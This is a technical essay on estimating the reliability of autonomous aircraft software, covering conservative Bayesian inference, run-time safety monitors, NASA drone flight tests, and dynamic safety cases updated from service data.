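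Choosing the prior is the hard part. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that people judge probabilities well mainly when they make many predictions and soon learn the outcomes, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. A specialist in critical software sees few products and seldom learns how often any of them would really fail. Assessors often choose a prior distribution because it is mathematically convenient, and that choice then partly determines their conclusion.

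Conservative Bayesian inference lets assessors state only the prior beliefs they can defend, then take the worst result compatible with them. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues worked on an early version in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). They started from the idea that experts can rarely assert a safety claim with certainty.

### Software that may never fail

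Strigini and Povyakalo's version needs only one belief, the probability p that the software is free of faults that could cause the failure in question within its operating domain. Design-stage evidence has to justify p. Faults that can't cause this failure don't affect p, and hardware breakdowns need a separate calculation.

Software without such a fault never fails, so if the probability p that the software has no such fault is 0.9, the chance of no failure is at least 90% however long the aircraft flies. A company relying on a measured failure rate would have to show a rate below about one failure in 100,000 flights to reach the same 90% over a lifetime of 10,000 flights, which would take about 300,000 failure-free flights.

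Flying raises the 90%. Suppose that the software, if it is faulty, gets through each flight with probability x. The chance of n flights without a failure is then p + (1 − p)x^n, because either the software has no fault or it has one and survives n times. The same reasoning gives the chance of n + m flights without a failure. Dividing that by the chance for n flights gives the chance of m more once n have gone well:

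[p + (1 − p)x^(n+m)] / [p + (1 − p)x^n]

Nobody knows x, the failure rate the software would have if it were faulty, so the assessor uses the value that gives the smallest result. Strigini and Povyakalo proved that it is enough to consider single values of x, because a probability distribution over many failure rates never gives a smaller result than the worst single rate.

The worst-case failure rate is neither very high nor very low. Software that fails on every second flight would have failed long before the thousandth, and software that fails once in a million flights will probably get through the next 1,000 as well. For 1,000 past flights, 1,000 future flights and a probability of p = 0.9 that the software is fault-free, the worst rate is about one failure in 1,390 flights. If 900 of 1,000 programs are fault-free and 100 fail at that rate, about 49 of the faulty programs get through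 the first 1,000 flights, which leaves 949 programs. About 24 of those 49 also get through the next 1,000, so 924 of the 949 survive, or 97.4%.

When n and m are equal, the minimum simplifies to 2√p/(1 + √p), which is 82.8% for p = 0.5. The same method gives the following lower limits after 1,000 failure-free flights:

| p | No failure in the next 100 flights | In the next 1,000 | In the next 5,000 |
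|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 99.6% | 97.4% | 94.0% |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 82.8% | 65.2% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| 0 | no useful limit | no useful limit | no useful limit |

With p = 0 the formula reduces to x^m, which can be arbitrarily close to zero. The worst case is then an assessor who was certain from the start that the software had one particular high failure rate, and no number of good flights can change that belief. Even a small p makes a large difference. After 1,000 good flights, Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who gave every failure rate equal weight, reached an even chance of 1,000 more. The worst-case method gives the same even chance when p is only one in nine.

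These percentages apply only to the question in the table. Of the 949 surviving programs, 900 are fault-free, which raises p from 90% to 95%, but this increase depends on the failure rate assumed for the faulty programs. If they failed only once in a million flights, nearly all of them would survive too, and p would still be about 90%. For this reason, Strigini and Povyakalo warn against drawing any other conclusion from the worst case. Salako and Muhammad (2025) write in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the conservatism is relative, because a prior that is pessimistic for one claim can be optimistic for another.

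The formula, like the 3/r rule, assumes that flights are independent and equally likely to fail. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from this assumption can change the results significantly. If failure-free flights tend to follow one another, a long clean record may reflect that pattern more than the quality of the software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* describes cases where the most pessimistic assessor grows less confident as failure-free runs accumulate, unless the assessor allows some chance that the software is fault-free.

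### Where p comes from

The result depends heavily on p. An assessor who starts with p = 0.5 needs 10,000 failure-free flights to reach 97.4%, while one who starts with p = 0.9 needs 1,000. Settling a disagreement about the design through more flying can therefore take thousands of additional flights.

Strigini and Povyakalo suggest two kinds of argument for p. One is a company's track record with similar products. To show with 95% confidence that its development process yields fault-free software at least nine times in ten, a company would need 29 fault-free products in a row. Few makers of autonomous aircraft have built 29 similar products. The company also can't know that its earlier products were fault-free, only that they have not failed yet. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* addresses this by using the earlier products' operating experience,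 but someone must still argue that the new product resembles them.

The other argument is based on the number of faults. Suppose developers expect a program to contain two relevant faults on average before verification, and their checks catch 95% of such faults. That leaves an average of 0.1 faults, and if faults occur independently, the chance that none remain is about 90%. The two-fault average and the 95% catch rate both come from past projects in which nobody knew the true number of faults.

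A formal proof supports p only to the extent that its specification is correct. The Swift's 51 proofs would have succeeded even if the code reversed a heading correction at the wrong moment. Following a standard such as DO-178C presumably also raises p, but how much is largely unknown. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) proposed experiments to test the theory that complying with standards justifies confidence that software is fault-free.

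Assessments made before service call for caution because they can be badly wrong. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) gives two examples from systems that had gone through expensive development and checking. The early Space Shuttle software had a one-in-67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), by the same three researchers, cites the Boeing 737 MAX as another example.

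For a neural network that recognises landing sites, the probability p that it is fault-free is close to zero, since almost any such network will misjudge some image. For complex software, Bishop and colleagues suggest the weaker belief that its failure rate is probably below some very small limit. Suppose an assessor is 80% sure that the software fails less than once in a million flights. Software that good has at most a 0.1% chance of failing over the next 1,000 flights, so treating it as fault-free hardly changes the estimate.

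This works only while far fewer flights are planned than the limit allows per failure. If the assessor can defend a limit of one failure in 1,000 flights, the worst-case estimate will still be one in 1,000 after a billion good flights, because the stated belief allows for software that is no better than that. The assessor would need more simulation or analysis to justify a lower limit.

A strong prior can still greatly reduce the testing needed. Bishop and colleagues compare two ways to show that self-driving cars have no more fatal accidents than the average American driver. The classical calculation requires 275 million miles without a fatality for 95% confidence. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times better than the target needs only 69 million fatality-free miles to reach 95%. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* explains that the two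 95% figures mean different things. The classical figure means that a car that misses the target would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test, while the Bayesian figure is the probability that this car meets the target. An assessor would also probably struggle to justify being 90% sure of a hundredfold margin before the cars had driven much.

### After the first failure

A single relevant failure proves that the software was not fault-free, so p falls to zero and the limits in the table no longer hold. Bishop and colleagues consider this total loss of confidence reasonable early on. For example, if a car should have fewer than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, an accident in the first 100,000 is a very strong warning.

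Assuming that no failure will occur becomes less reasonable as the fleet grows. A system that fails exactly as often as its target allows has about a 10% chance of failing within the first tenth of its target mean time between failures, and about a 50% chance within the first 70%. A large fleet of acceptable aircraft will therefore eventually have a failure, and its operator will need a way to reason about the system's reliability afterwards.

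In Salako and Muhammad's method, the assessor divides the possible failure rates into bands and states a probability for each, instead of stating a single p. From these probabilities, their theorem gives the lowest chance of m more good flights after any number of successes and failures. More successes raise that chance and more failures lower it.

One failure still severely limits the reliability an assessor can claim. Suppose the assessor assigns 90% probability to failure rates below one in a million flights, 9% to rates between that and one in 10,000, and 1% to anything worse. In the worst case consistent with these figures, the whole 90% falls on a failure rate of zero, so one failure rules out that band. However many failure-free flights follow, the guaranteed probability of another 1,000 without failure can't exceed about 90.5%, the figure for software that fails once in 10,000 flights.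 Without the failure, it could have approached 99.9%.

An assessor may find this too harsh because they never meant that software in the best band would be perfect. To fix this, the assessor can state more detailed beliefs, for example by splitting the best band in two. Salako and Muhammad show that the worst case approaches the ordinary Bayesian answer as the bands get finer. But each extra band needs its own justification, and assessors who choose the bands only after seeing the failure could pick ones that give a favourable result.

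### Releasing an aircraft by stages

Companies commonly put a few aircraft into service first and add more if nothing goes wrong. Bishop and colleagues call this "confidence bootstrapping". They use the worst-case formula to calculate how far each stage can safely extend, which they call the confidence horizon.

With p = 0.9 and a required 95% chance of no failure, the horizon is about three times the flying already done. A company with 1,000 good flights could plan about 3,000 more before reviewing the evidence. If those were also good, it would have about 4,000 good flights and a horizon of about 12,000.

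In calendar time, the horizon depends on how fast the fleet grows. One good year supports three more years of flying if the fleet stays the same size, but only one more if the company adds aircraft at a steady rate, because the total number of flights then grows with the square of time and quadruples by the end of the second year.

Bishop and colleagues also follow a fleet of five vehicles for restricted sites, with a p of 0.92. After two years, the company starts adding ten vehicles a month, and the horizon drops to 10 months. If it instead adds three a month for a year and then ten, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. An authority that wanted at least a year's warning could therefore approve the slower expansion and refuse the faster one.

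A worked example for a more complex system, a self-driving car on public roads, assumes 80% confidence that the accident rate is below one in 100 million kilometres and requires a 90% chance of no accident. One test car drives for a month, then three cars for a month, then nine for a month. After 13 car-months without an accident, the nine cars can continue for about 4.3 months.

Each stage allows a 5% or 10% chance of failure, but these risks don't accumulate over many stages if p is right. Fault-free software never fails, so with p = 0.9 the chance of a failure over the whole programme is at most 10%, provided that the company stops at the first failure.

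If p is wrong, the people near the first aircraft bear the consequences. Before any flights, the formula guarantees only p and puts no limit on how soon faulty software might fail. Staging exposes fewer people at first but doesn't make an early flight safer for anyone underneath it, so the first stage needs protection that doesn't depend on p, such as a safety pilot or empty ground below. The case for each later stage should include more than the absence of accidents, such as a review of near misses and a check that the assumptions in the hazard analysis still hold.

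The formula, like any use of a flight record, requires future flights to resemble past ones. It works well when an operator adds a tenth aircraft to a route that nine have flown. If the nine move to a denser city, as British operators may do when they advance from SAIL 2 to SAIL 3, the formula applies only with a separate argument that the city brings no new dangers.

### Flight data for the software, proof for its monitor

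Autonomous software that is too complex for a credible estimate of p can fly with a safety monitor, a simpler component that watches it and takes over when a limit is reached. Engineers call this run-time assurance. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues write in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) that, under the aircraft development standards, a company might develop the monitor to level A and the complex function only to level C.

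Multiplying the failure rates of the software and the monitor gives the rate at which both fail together only if the two fail independently. Suppose each misses a dangerous landing site once in 1,000 landings, so that the product is one in a million. Suppose also that one landing in 100 is dusty, and that each component misses the danger on one dusty landing in ten and never otherwise. Each still has an overall rate of one in 1,000. Even if the two are otherwise independent, both miss the danger on one dusty landing in 100, which is one landing in 10,000 overall, or 100 times the product.

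In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) found that it is valid to multiply the failure rate of the complex component by the probability that the simple one is imperfect, meaning that it has any fault that could let a dangerous failure through. Littlewood had met the problem in the early 1990s at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that they were all correct. The backup was hard-wired and so simple that it might have had no design faults.

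A perfect monitor catches every software failure, so an accident requires both a software failure and an imperfect monitor. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect monitor misses every software failure. Dust during a landing affects the chance that the software fails, but not whether the monitor contains a fault, because any fault was already there before the flight. The probability that the software fails can therefore be multiplied by the probability that the monitor is imperfect.

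If the software fails once in 1,000 landings and the monitor has a 1/100 chance of being imperfect, the chance of an accident on a given landing is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. About 3,000 landings without a software failure would support the one-in-1,000 figure at 95% confidence. Testing the whole system to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 landings. The test team has to count every software failure, including those the monitor caught.

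The figure of one in 100,000 is an average over two situations. There is a 99% chance that the monitor is perfect, in which case none of the next 10,000 landings will end in an accident of this kind. If it is imperfect, which has a 1% chance, about ten will in the worst case. A company that reports only the average hides the possibility of several accidents from the same cause.

Assessors also don't know either number exactly, and their doubts about the two may be linked. If the software fails in testing because the developers misunderstood a requirement, they may have made the same mistake in the monitor. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand…*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues found that an assessor's beliefs about the two channels are not independent, even when one channel is only "quasi-perfect". Littlewood and Rushby add an allowance for causes common to both. They suggest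 one in 100,000, which doubles the result here to about two in 100,000. Making the monitor ten times more trustworthy would then lower the total only to about 1.1 in 100,000.

They also report a method that does not assume the beliefs are independent, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Suppose an assessor is 95% sure of the 1/1,000 and 90% sure that the monitor's chance of being imperfect is below 1/100. The claims multiply to 1/100,000 and the doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so the assessor can be 85% sure that the accident rate is below one in 100,000.

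The 1/100 is 1 − p, so it has the same weakness as p. Littlewood and Rushby think that values from 1/100 to 1/10,000 are credible for software with a simple design and a thorough analysis, but acknowledge that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities. A monitor is still a better candidate for these values than the software it watches. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) combines the two approaches by applying conservative Bayesian inference to the monitoring channel of an autonomous vehicle.

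### NASA's flights with a monitor

NASA tested run-time assurance on a drone with eight rotors at its Langley Research Center in Virginia. Ancel, Moore and colleagues, in *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, describe a commercial autopilot, which they treated as untrusted, and a separate set of computers that watched it. The monitoring system had a fixed response to each danger:

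- If satellite navigation degraded too far or the battery had less than 200 seconds of flight left, the drone was to land at once.
- If the pilot's radio link failed, it was to fly to an assigned landing place.
- If it came within 50 feet of an obstacle, it was to hover.
- If a loss of control became likely enough and there were people where the drone would fall, it was to land at once or fly to the assigned place, depending on the estimated risk.

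When several dangers arose together, the system chose the most urgent response, with an immediate landing first and hovering last.

The team first made 61 flights, from August 2021 to July 2022, in which the system only recorded what it would have done. Engineers checked the recordings after each flight. In the next 54 flights, up to October 2023, the system could command the autopilot. The pilot had a switch that cut the connection.

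On flight 97, the drone came too close to a building twice, and each time the system made it hover until the pilot flew it clear. The drone then approached a crowd and a building at the same time. The system correctly chose to fly to the assigned landing place, which had priority over hovering. It ordered an immediate landing when the drone was between two more buildings and above a denser crowd. The pilot took back control within seconds and continued the flight.

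The buildings and crowds were simulated, and the wind was fixed at 8 metres per second, a setting that kept the estimated likelihood of losing control high enough for a crowd to trigger a response. The team could therefore test dangerous situations safely, but could not test whether the drone would have detected a real building missing from its map. Ancel and colleagues say that the virtual hazards gave good verification results but did not achieve full validation. The flights showed that the system behaved as its designers intended, without establishing that this behaviour would be right over a real city.

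Flight 115 included an event that the monitoring system did not handle. The radio link that carried data to the ground station weakened, and the autopilot's safety routine started flying the drone to a landing place before the monitoring system had responded to a nearby virtual building. The pilot made the drone hover and waited about a minute for the signal to recover. Later the monitoring system detected a low battery and called for an immediate landing. The pilot disconnected the system, flew back towards the launch point and landed there. Without a pilot, the drone would have had to land wherever it was.

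The flights support the timing and the priorities well. Even if all 54 had gone perfectly, they would rule out only failure rates above about 5.4% per flight, so they can't justify claiming only a 1/100 chance that the system is imperfect. The support for that claim has to come from the system's design, which was simple only in parts. The team used formal methods to develop one part, which checked whether the autopilot could carry out a command. This part never had to refuse a command in flight, so the evidence that it would do so correctly comes from laboratory tests.

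The battery monitor, by contrast, used an electrochemical model. In flights in 2019 and 2020, Young, Ancel and colleagues found that battery models could become unstable with unfiltered inputs. They added a constraint to keep the calculated charge from going negative (*Flight Testing of In-Time Safety Assurance Technologies for UAS Operations*). A monitor that needs such corrections is hard to call possibly perfect. A safety case could claim a low probability of imperfection for the command checker and treat the battery monitor as ordinary software with a failure rate.

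The test system also had no independent controller to fly the drone if the autopilot lost control. All the monitor's commands went through the autopilot it was meant to guard against. Ancel and colleagues say a full version would need a separate, highly assured controller. Without one, the Littlewood and Rushby bound does not cover failures in which the autopilot can't carry out the monitor's commands.

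### Whether the monitor watches for the right hazard

Even a perfect monitor detects only the dangers its designers specified. On the first AACUS flight, the landing software chose a spot that met every written requirement but was too close to people. A monitor proved correct against those requirements would have accepted it.

Littlewood and Rushby describe a flight from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 on which two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer was giving correct commands, but a fault prevented them from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could warn of low fuel, but the warning computer was designed to ignore it unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not register them as failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.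 Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check conditions taken from the safety case for the whole system, such as enough fuel in each tank, rather than the detailed requirements of the component it watches.

That is harder for a learned function. Fenn and colleagues note that checking whether an output lies in a plausible range may not show whether it is safe. A landing site 40 metres ahead is a plausible output even if a child is standing on it. A monitor that could recognise the child would need cameras or lidar and probably its own neural network, so it would be about as hard to verify as the landing software.

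A monitor can also cause harm by acting when nothing is wrong. The A340's designers may have ignored the separate fuel warning to avoid false alarms. An unnecessary reactor shutdown loses money, but a drone that lands unnecessarily may come down on a road. Littlewood and Rushby treat false alarms as a separate risk, with its own rate and consequences, which a low rate of missed dangers doesn't reduce.

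Suppose the hazard analysis missed a hazard, so the monitor was never designed to detect 5% of the software's dangerous failures. With one software failure in 1,000 landings, those alone would cause an accident on one landing in 20,000. Adding the 1/100 doubt about whether the monitor handles the other failures gives about one in 17,000, nearly six times the original bound. More proof that the monitor meets its specification would hardly change this figure.

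Flight evidence can help test the 5%, because each failure of the autonomous software also tests the monitor. If the software had failed 20 times and the monitor had caught every failure, the team could say with 95% confidence that the monitor misses less than about 14% of such failures. At one failure in 1,000 landings, 20 failures would take about 20,000 landings. Engineers can stage failures much faster, but only kinds they have already thought of, and the monitor probably has a rule for those.

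## Updating the safety case from service data

A safety case sets out how its writers expect an aircraft to behave, and data from service can show whether they were right. Aviation companies have long tracked hazards and measured safety performance through their safety management systems, the procedures they use to manage risk from day to day. These systems need not refer to the argument in a safety case, so the argument can go out of date even while the company keeps collecting measurements. Denney, Habli and Pai proposed in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015) that monitoring in service should trigger changes to the argument.

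A safety indicator links service data to a claim in the safety case. It consists of a metric, a threshold and an exposure. Take the claim that the supply helicopter breaks off its approach if the landing site stops being fit. The metric could be the number of times the helicopter kept descending after a person or vehicle entered the site. The threshold could be one, and the exposure 200 intrusions. If the helicopter keeps descending twice within 200 intrusions, the owner reopens the claim and re-examines the simulations, the proof and the test flights that support it. The indicator shows which part of the argument is in doubt, but engineers still have to find out why.

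### A taxiing aircraft with five barriers

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses illustrative numbers to work through an example in which an aircraft taxis by itself along the centre line of a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a conventional controller steers. The accident to avoid is running off the side of the runway. The example covers one set of conditions: a wet runway at dusk in poor visibility, no crosswind, and a speed of 25 knots.

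The risk model represents an accident as a chain of events with barriers between them. The chain starts with a cause, such as a controller malfunction or centre-line markings that the camera can't see. Either can make the aircraft stray too far from the centre line, after which it may leave the runway. Four barriers help keep the aircraft from straying: a runtime monitor, a backup controller, redundant equipment, and a "perception failover" that disengages the neural network. The fifth barrier, emergency braking, applies once the aircraft has strayed. Each cause and each barrier has a probability, and the model combines these into a probability of leaving the runway. A measurement of one barrier therefore changes the estimated probability of an accident, even if no accident has happened.

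The perception failover worked in 24 of 32 flight tests before service. Denney and Pai represent this as a beta distribution, a curve over the possible success rates, with a mean of 24/32, or 0.75. After y successes in n further operations, the updated mean is (24 + y)/(32 + n).

Suppose the operator wants aircraft to clear the runway sooner, so it lets the neural network stay engaged longer before the failover acts. Over the next ten operations in these conditions, the barrier fails to meet its original requirement four times. The mean falls to 30/42, or 0.714. Each failure also counts as an occasion when the markings were obscured, which raises the estimate for that cause from 5% to 6.7%. Together, these changes raise the estimated chance of leaving the runway from 1.60 to 2.39 per 100,000 operations.

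The new estimate is 1.49 times the old one, a figure that Denney and Pai call the risk ratio. The scenario is still classified as low-risk because the categories are broad, so anyone who checked only the category would conclude that the change had not increased the risk.

The operator then lets the aircraft stray further before the emergency brakes come on. If braking succeeds about 96% of the time, as Denney and Pai suppose, the estimated chance of leaving the runway rises to about 2.4 per 10,000, which is higher than the target level of safety allows.

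| | Before service | Failover relaxed | Braking relaxed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failover works | 75% | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Markings obscured | 5% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Chance of leaving the runway, per 100,000 operations | 1.60 | 2.39 | about 24 |
| Risk ratio | 1 | 1.49 | about 15 |

If the risk is proportional to the brakes' failure rate, the tenfold jump in the last column implies that the original brakes failed only about four times in 1,000. The brakes are the last barrier in the chain, so no later barrier can compensate if they perform worse.

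### Practical drift

Nobody in this example meant to make the aircraft less safe. Each change moved traffic along a little faster, and no accident followed. Denney and Pai call this gradual loss of safety margin practical drift. They compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which isn't always unsafe but is generally riskier.

Accident counts are a poor way to detect drift. At 2.4 per 10,000, an operator has a 79% chance of completing 1,000 operations in these conditions without an aircraft leaving the runway, compared with 98% at the original rate, which was one-fifteenth as high. By the 3/r rule, ruling out the higher rate at 95% confidence would take about 12,500 operations in these conditions without such an accident. If one taxi operation in ten takes place in these conditions, the operator would need about 125,000 operations in all.

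People may treat each month without an incident as a reason to relax another safety setting. If the failover acts late and nothing goes wrong, the late setting starts to look normal, and people use it as the baseline for the next proposed change.

Measuring the barriers can reveal the change much sooner, provided that the operator keeps measuring against the original requirement, as Denney and Pai insist. When the operator relaxed the failover, the metric still counted every disengagement that came later than the safety case allowed. If the operator had updated the metric along with the setting, many or all of the four failures might not have been counted. Similarly, an operator who records how late the brakes come on will see the relaxation the first time they are used. Counting only the times the brakes fail to keep the aircraft on the runway would take years to produce useful data.

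Denney and Pai also suggest calculating the risk ratio at regular intervals and fitting a line through the results. An upward slope would be a warning even if no single value looked alarming. Their software, AdvoCATE, imports measurements as they arrive and shows each indicator in green or red beside the claim or barrier it belongs to.

Drift in this sense comes from changes inside the system, which Denney and Pai distinguish from changes in its surroundings. Their example contains both. The estimate for obscured markings rose by a third, while the failover's estimated failure rate rose by only a seventh, from 25% to 28.6%. Multiplying the two increases gives a ratio of 1.52, close to the reported 1.49, so most of the first rise in risk came from the runway rather than from the operator's decision. Restoring the old failover setting would not correct that part of the rise, because the markings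 would still be hard to see.

### How much ten operations can show

For the perception failover, Denney and Pai set a threshold of at most two failures in ten operations. With so few operations, chance has a large effect. A barrier that still worked 75% of the time, as in the flight tests, would exceed the threshold in 47% of samples of ten. A barrier that had declined to 60% would stay within the threshold in 17% of samples. Even the four failures in the example are weak evidence of a decline, since an unchanged barrier would fail at least that often in 22% of samples. A threshold like this can justify an investigation, but it is too weak a basis for grounding a fleet or reassuring a regulator.

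The updated mean has the opposite problem of reacting slowly. The barrier worked in only 60% of the service operations, but the 32 earlier tests keep the estimate at 71%. If the barrier kept working only 60% of the time, the estimate would still be about 64% after 100 operations. The formula treats the tests and the service record as samples of one fixed success rate, although the operator has changed when the barrier acts. It would be better to report the service figure separately so that reviewers can see the gap.

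The example also has a problem in how it counts successes. It treats the six operations without a failure as successful disengagements when updating the barrier, and as operations in which the markings were visible when updating the cause. But if the markings were visible and nothing else required the failover, the barrier was not needed in those six operations, and it failed all four times it was needed. Adding four failures and no successes to the test results would lower the mean to 0.667. An indicator for a barrier should divide the barrier's failures by the number of times it was needed. That number is often hard to get from flight logs, which may not record a danger that the aircraft never detected.

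Denney and Pai start from a limit of one runway departure in a million taxi operations. They suppose that a tenth of operations take place in the example's wet, dim conditions, and set a limit of one in 100,000 for those. That already allows one departure per million operations overall, so the other 900,000 would have to have none. The example's starting estimate of 1.60 per 100,000 also exceeds the one-in-100,000 limit. The numbers are illustrative, so these problems don't undermine the method, but an operator who copied the procedure would have to divide the overall limit among all the conditions in which the aircraft taxis.

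Denney and Pai acknowledge several limits. The binomial model, in which every operation is an independent trial with the same chance of success, may suit the data only at first, so engineers have to keep checking that it still applies. The model also assumes that the tests were representative of service, which the safety case has to show. Denney and Pai chose the beta distribution partly because it makes the calculation easy. Their software passes only the means through the risk model, not the spread around them, so it treats a barrier with 24 successes in 32 tests the same as one with 24,000 in 32,000. Their example covers one set of conditions, but an estimate for the whole aircraft would have to combine many.

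They also accept that people may doubt any probability calculated for such rare events. They have not yet tried conservative Bayesian inference in place of the beta distribution. For now they rely on the risk ratio, which avoids part of the problem. If the same error made both the original and updated estimates ten times too low, the ratio would still be right. But a missing hazard distorts the ratio. Suppose the analysis overlooked a cause that sends aircraft off the runway ten times in 100,000 operations. The total would then have risen from 11.6 to 12.39, a ratio of only 1.07, and the operator would be focusing on the smaller part of the risk.

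Some dangers arise without any warning that an indicator could detect. In *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025) studied more than 5,000 simulated drone flights designed to challenge an open-source obstacle-avoidance program. They looked for hesitation, meaning inconsistent or erratic steering commands. In their two data sets, 11% to 36% of unsafe states occurred without significant hesitation beforehand. Hesitation was also often a false alarm, since only 50% to 74% of uncertain decisions led to an unsafe state.

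When a detector that Khatiri and colleagues trained on normal flights gave a warning, it picked up the first hesitation about 46 seconds, on average, before the drone came within a metre of an obstacle. Hesitation would therefore be a useful indicator for a delivery fleet, and it would be far more frequent than crashes. But a fall in hesitation would not prove that the fleet had become safer, because the drones might be flying towards obstacles without hesitating, as some of the simulated ones did.

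### Reopening and repairing the argument

When an indicator crosses its threshold, someone has to work out which claims it affects and what new evidence those claims need. This is easier if the argument and the indicators match. Denney and Pai define a match as having an indicator for every number the argument relies on, and an explanation in the argument of why those indicators together show that the aircraft is safe. The argument may also contain reasoning that nobody can measure, such as why the hazard list is complete, and no indicator will show if that reasoning is wrong.

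*Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) describes software that reconfigures itself while running. Engineers write a partial safety case in advance, and the software completes it by verifying each new configuration before adopting it. One example is an underwater vehicle that changes its speed and switches sensors on or off when a sensor's performance changes. If the vehicle spends two seconds searching without finding a configuration that meets its requirements, it stops and waits.

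Stopping is a safe default under water, but a fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, and a drone can hover only while its battery lasts. The method also depends on the requirements and the underlying vehicle being correct, so it would not catch an omission like the one that let the AACUS helicopter choose a spot too close to people.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, leave more of the repair to people. They complain that safety cases for autonomous systems are still mostly maintained by hand, at high cost and with many errors, and that analyses of a change tend to put too much of the case in doubt. Their framework has three phases:

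- During design, engineers prove what they can and label each claim that depends on an assumption about operation.
- In service, monitors check those assumptions and keep a confidence score for each claim. If an assumption fails, or the score drops below a set level such as 0.95, the software marks the claim as reopened and attaches the relevant log.
- After a reopened claim or a change to the system, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. They then decide whether each doubtful claim needs a new proof, more simulation or a manual review, starting with those that matter most for safety or cost least to repair.

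So far Abeywickrama and colleagues have built only the design phase. They demonstrated it on a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one limit, and halts for retrieval when it passes a higher one. Engineers use the program PRISM to calculate the probabilities of different mission outcomes. If those results change, an add-on rewrites the corresponding part of the argument. Engineers still have to link results from the other verification program, which checks the robot's logic, by hand. The monitoring and repair phases exist only as designs, so there is no evidence yet of how many claims a real fleet's data would reopen in a month or whether engineers could keep up.

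Automatic rewriting keeps the documents consistent with the latest results, but a consistent document can still contain a bad argument. If a new calculation doubles the chance of a flat battery, the software can update the figure, but a person still has to judge whether the higher risk is acceptable. Abeywickrama and colleagues would therefore keep people in charge of the high-stakes claims. Their framework doesn't settle whether the aircraft should keep flying, fly only in some conditions, or stay on the ground while a claim is open, so someone with authority over the operation has to decide.

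### Data between flights

NASA has tested some of the measuring equipment that such a safety case would need. In NASA's concept, an "in-time" safety management system collects data continuously, looks for rising risk, and recommends or takes action. Some parts respond within seconds, while others look for trends over days or longer. *Testing of Advanced Capabilities to Enable In-time Safety Management and Assurance* (Moore, Young and colleagues, 2024) reports on tests before, during and after flight. The in-flight tests are the flights of the monitored eight-rotor drone at Langley.

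Before a flight, software assessed the planned route for hazards such as strong wind, radio interference, poor satellite navigation, nearby buildings and people below. It warned the operator of dangerous segments, and the operator could change the plan and have it reassessed. The record of these warnings could be as useful to a safety case as the warnings themselves, because it would show if operators began to accept routes they used to reject, even if no accident had happened yet.

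After flights, Moore and colleagues looked for anomalies that appear only when many similar flights are compared. For example, a motor that draws slightly more current each week may look normal on any one flight. One team applied a method from space operations to a small set of flight logs. Another used a larger set that included logs posted on web forums by hobbyists and other drone users. People probably post logs more often when something has gone wrong, so the forum data can help engineers discover kinds of failure but can't show how common they are. NASA also created a way to report drone incidents through the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. In these reports, people can explain things a flight log would not show, such as why a crew skipped a check.

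Engineers can also use post-flight data to correct the models used before and during flight. If batteries run down faster than the planning software predicts, they can adjust the prediction. They should also check which claims in the safety case relied on the old prediction.

### Who keeps the case up to date

Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Piper Alpha fire, wanted safety cases to be part of a continuing dialogue between operator and regulator. In British military aviation, this duty falls to the safety case's owner, and the Military Aviation Authority's rule on safety cases allows only one owner at a time. During procurement, the owner is the official responsible for the programme. Before the aircraft puts anyone's life at risk in service, ownership passes to the operating duty holder, the senior officer answerable for that risk. If a contractor does the flying, it passes to an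 accountable manager instead.

The owner of the safety case decides when it needs a review, after consulting the engineers responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness. Manufacturers, maintenance organisations and airfields supply parts of the case but do not own it, and they must report any deviation or deficiency that might affect it. If two organisations fly the same type of aircraft for different purposes, each has its own case. This suits the differences in how they fly, but one organisation can learn from a failure in the other's fleet only if it hears about it.

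Besides the yearly review, the rule lists events that should prompt another one. They include:

- a change in where or how the aircraft operates, or in its design
- a significant airworthiness concern
- an accident or major incident, with the review completed before flying resumes if necessary
- the start of a riskier kind of flying
- wider industry adoption of a new safety technology, even if nothing about the aircraft has changed
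- a new duty holder taking over

After the yearly review, the duty holder signs a statement that every risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable, notes any concerns, and presents the statement to a superior. Old versions of the safety case report stay on file, so a later reviewer can compare what an earlier owner believed with what happened.

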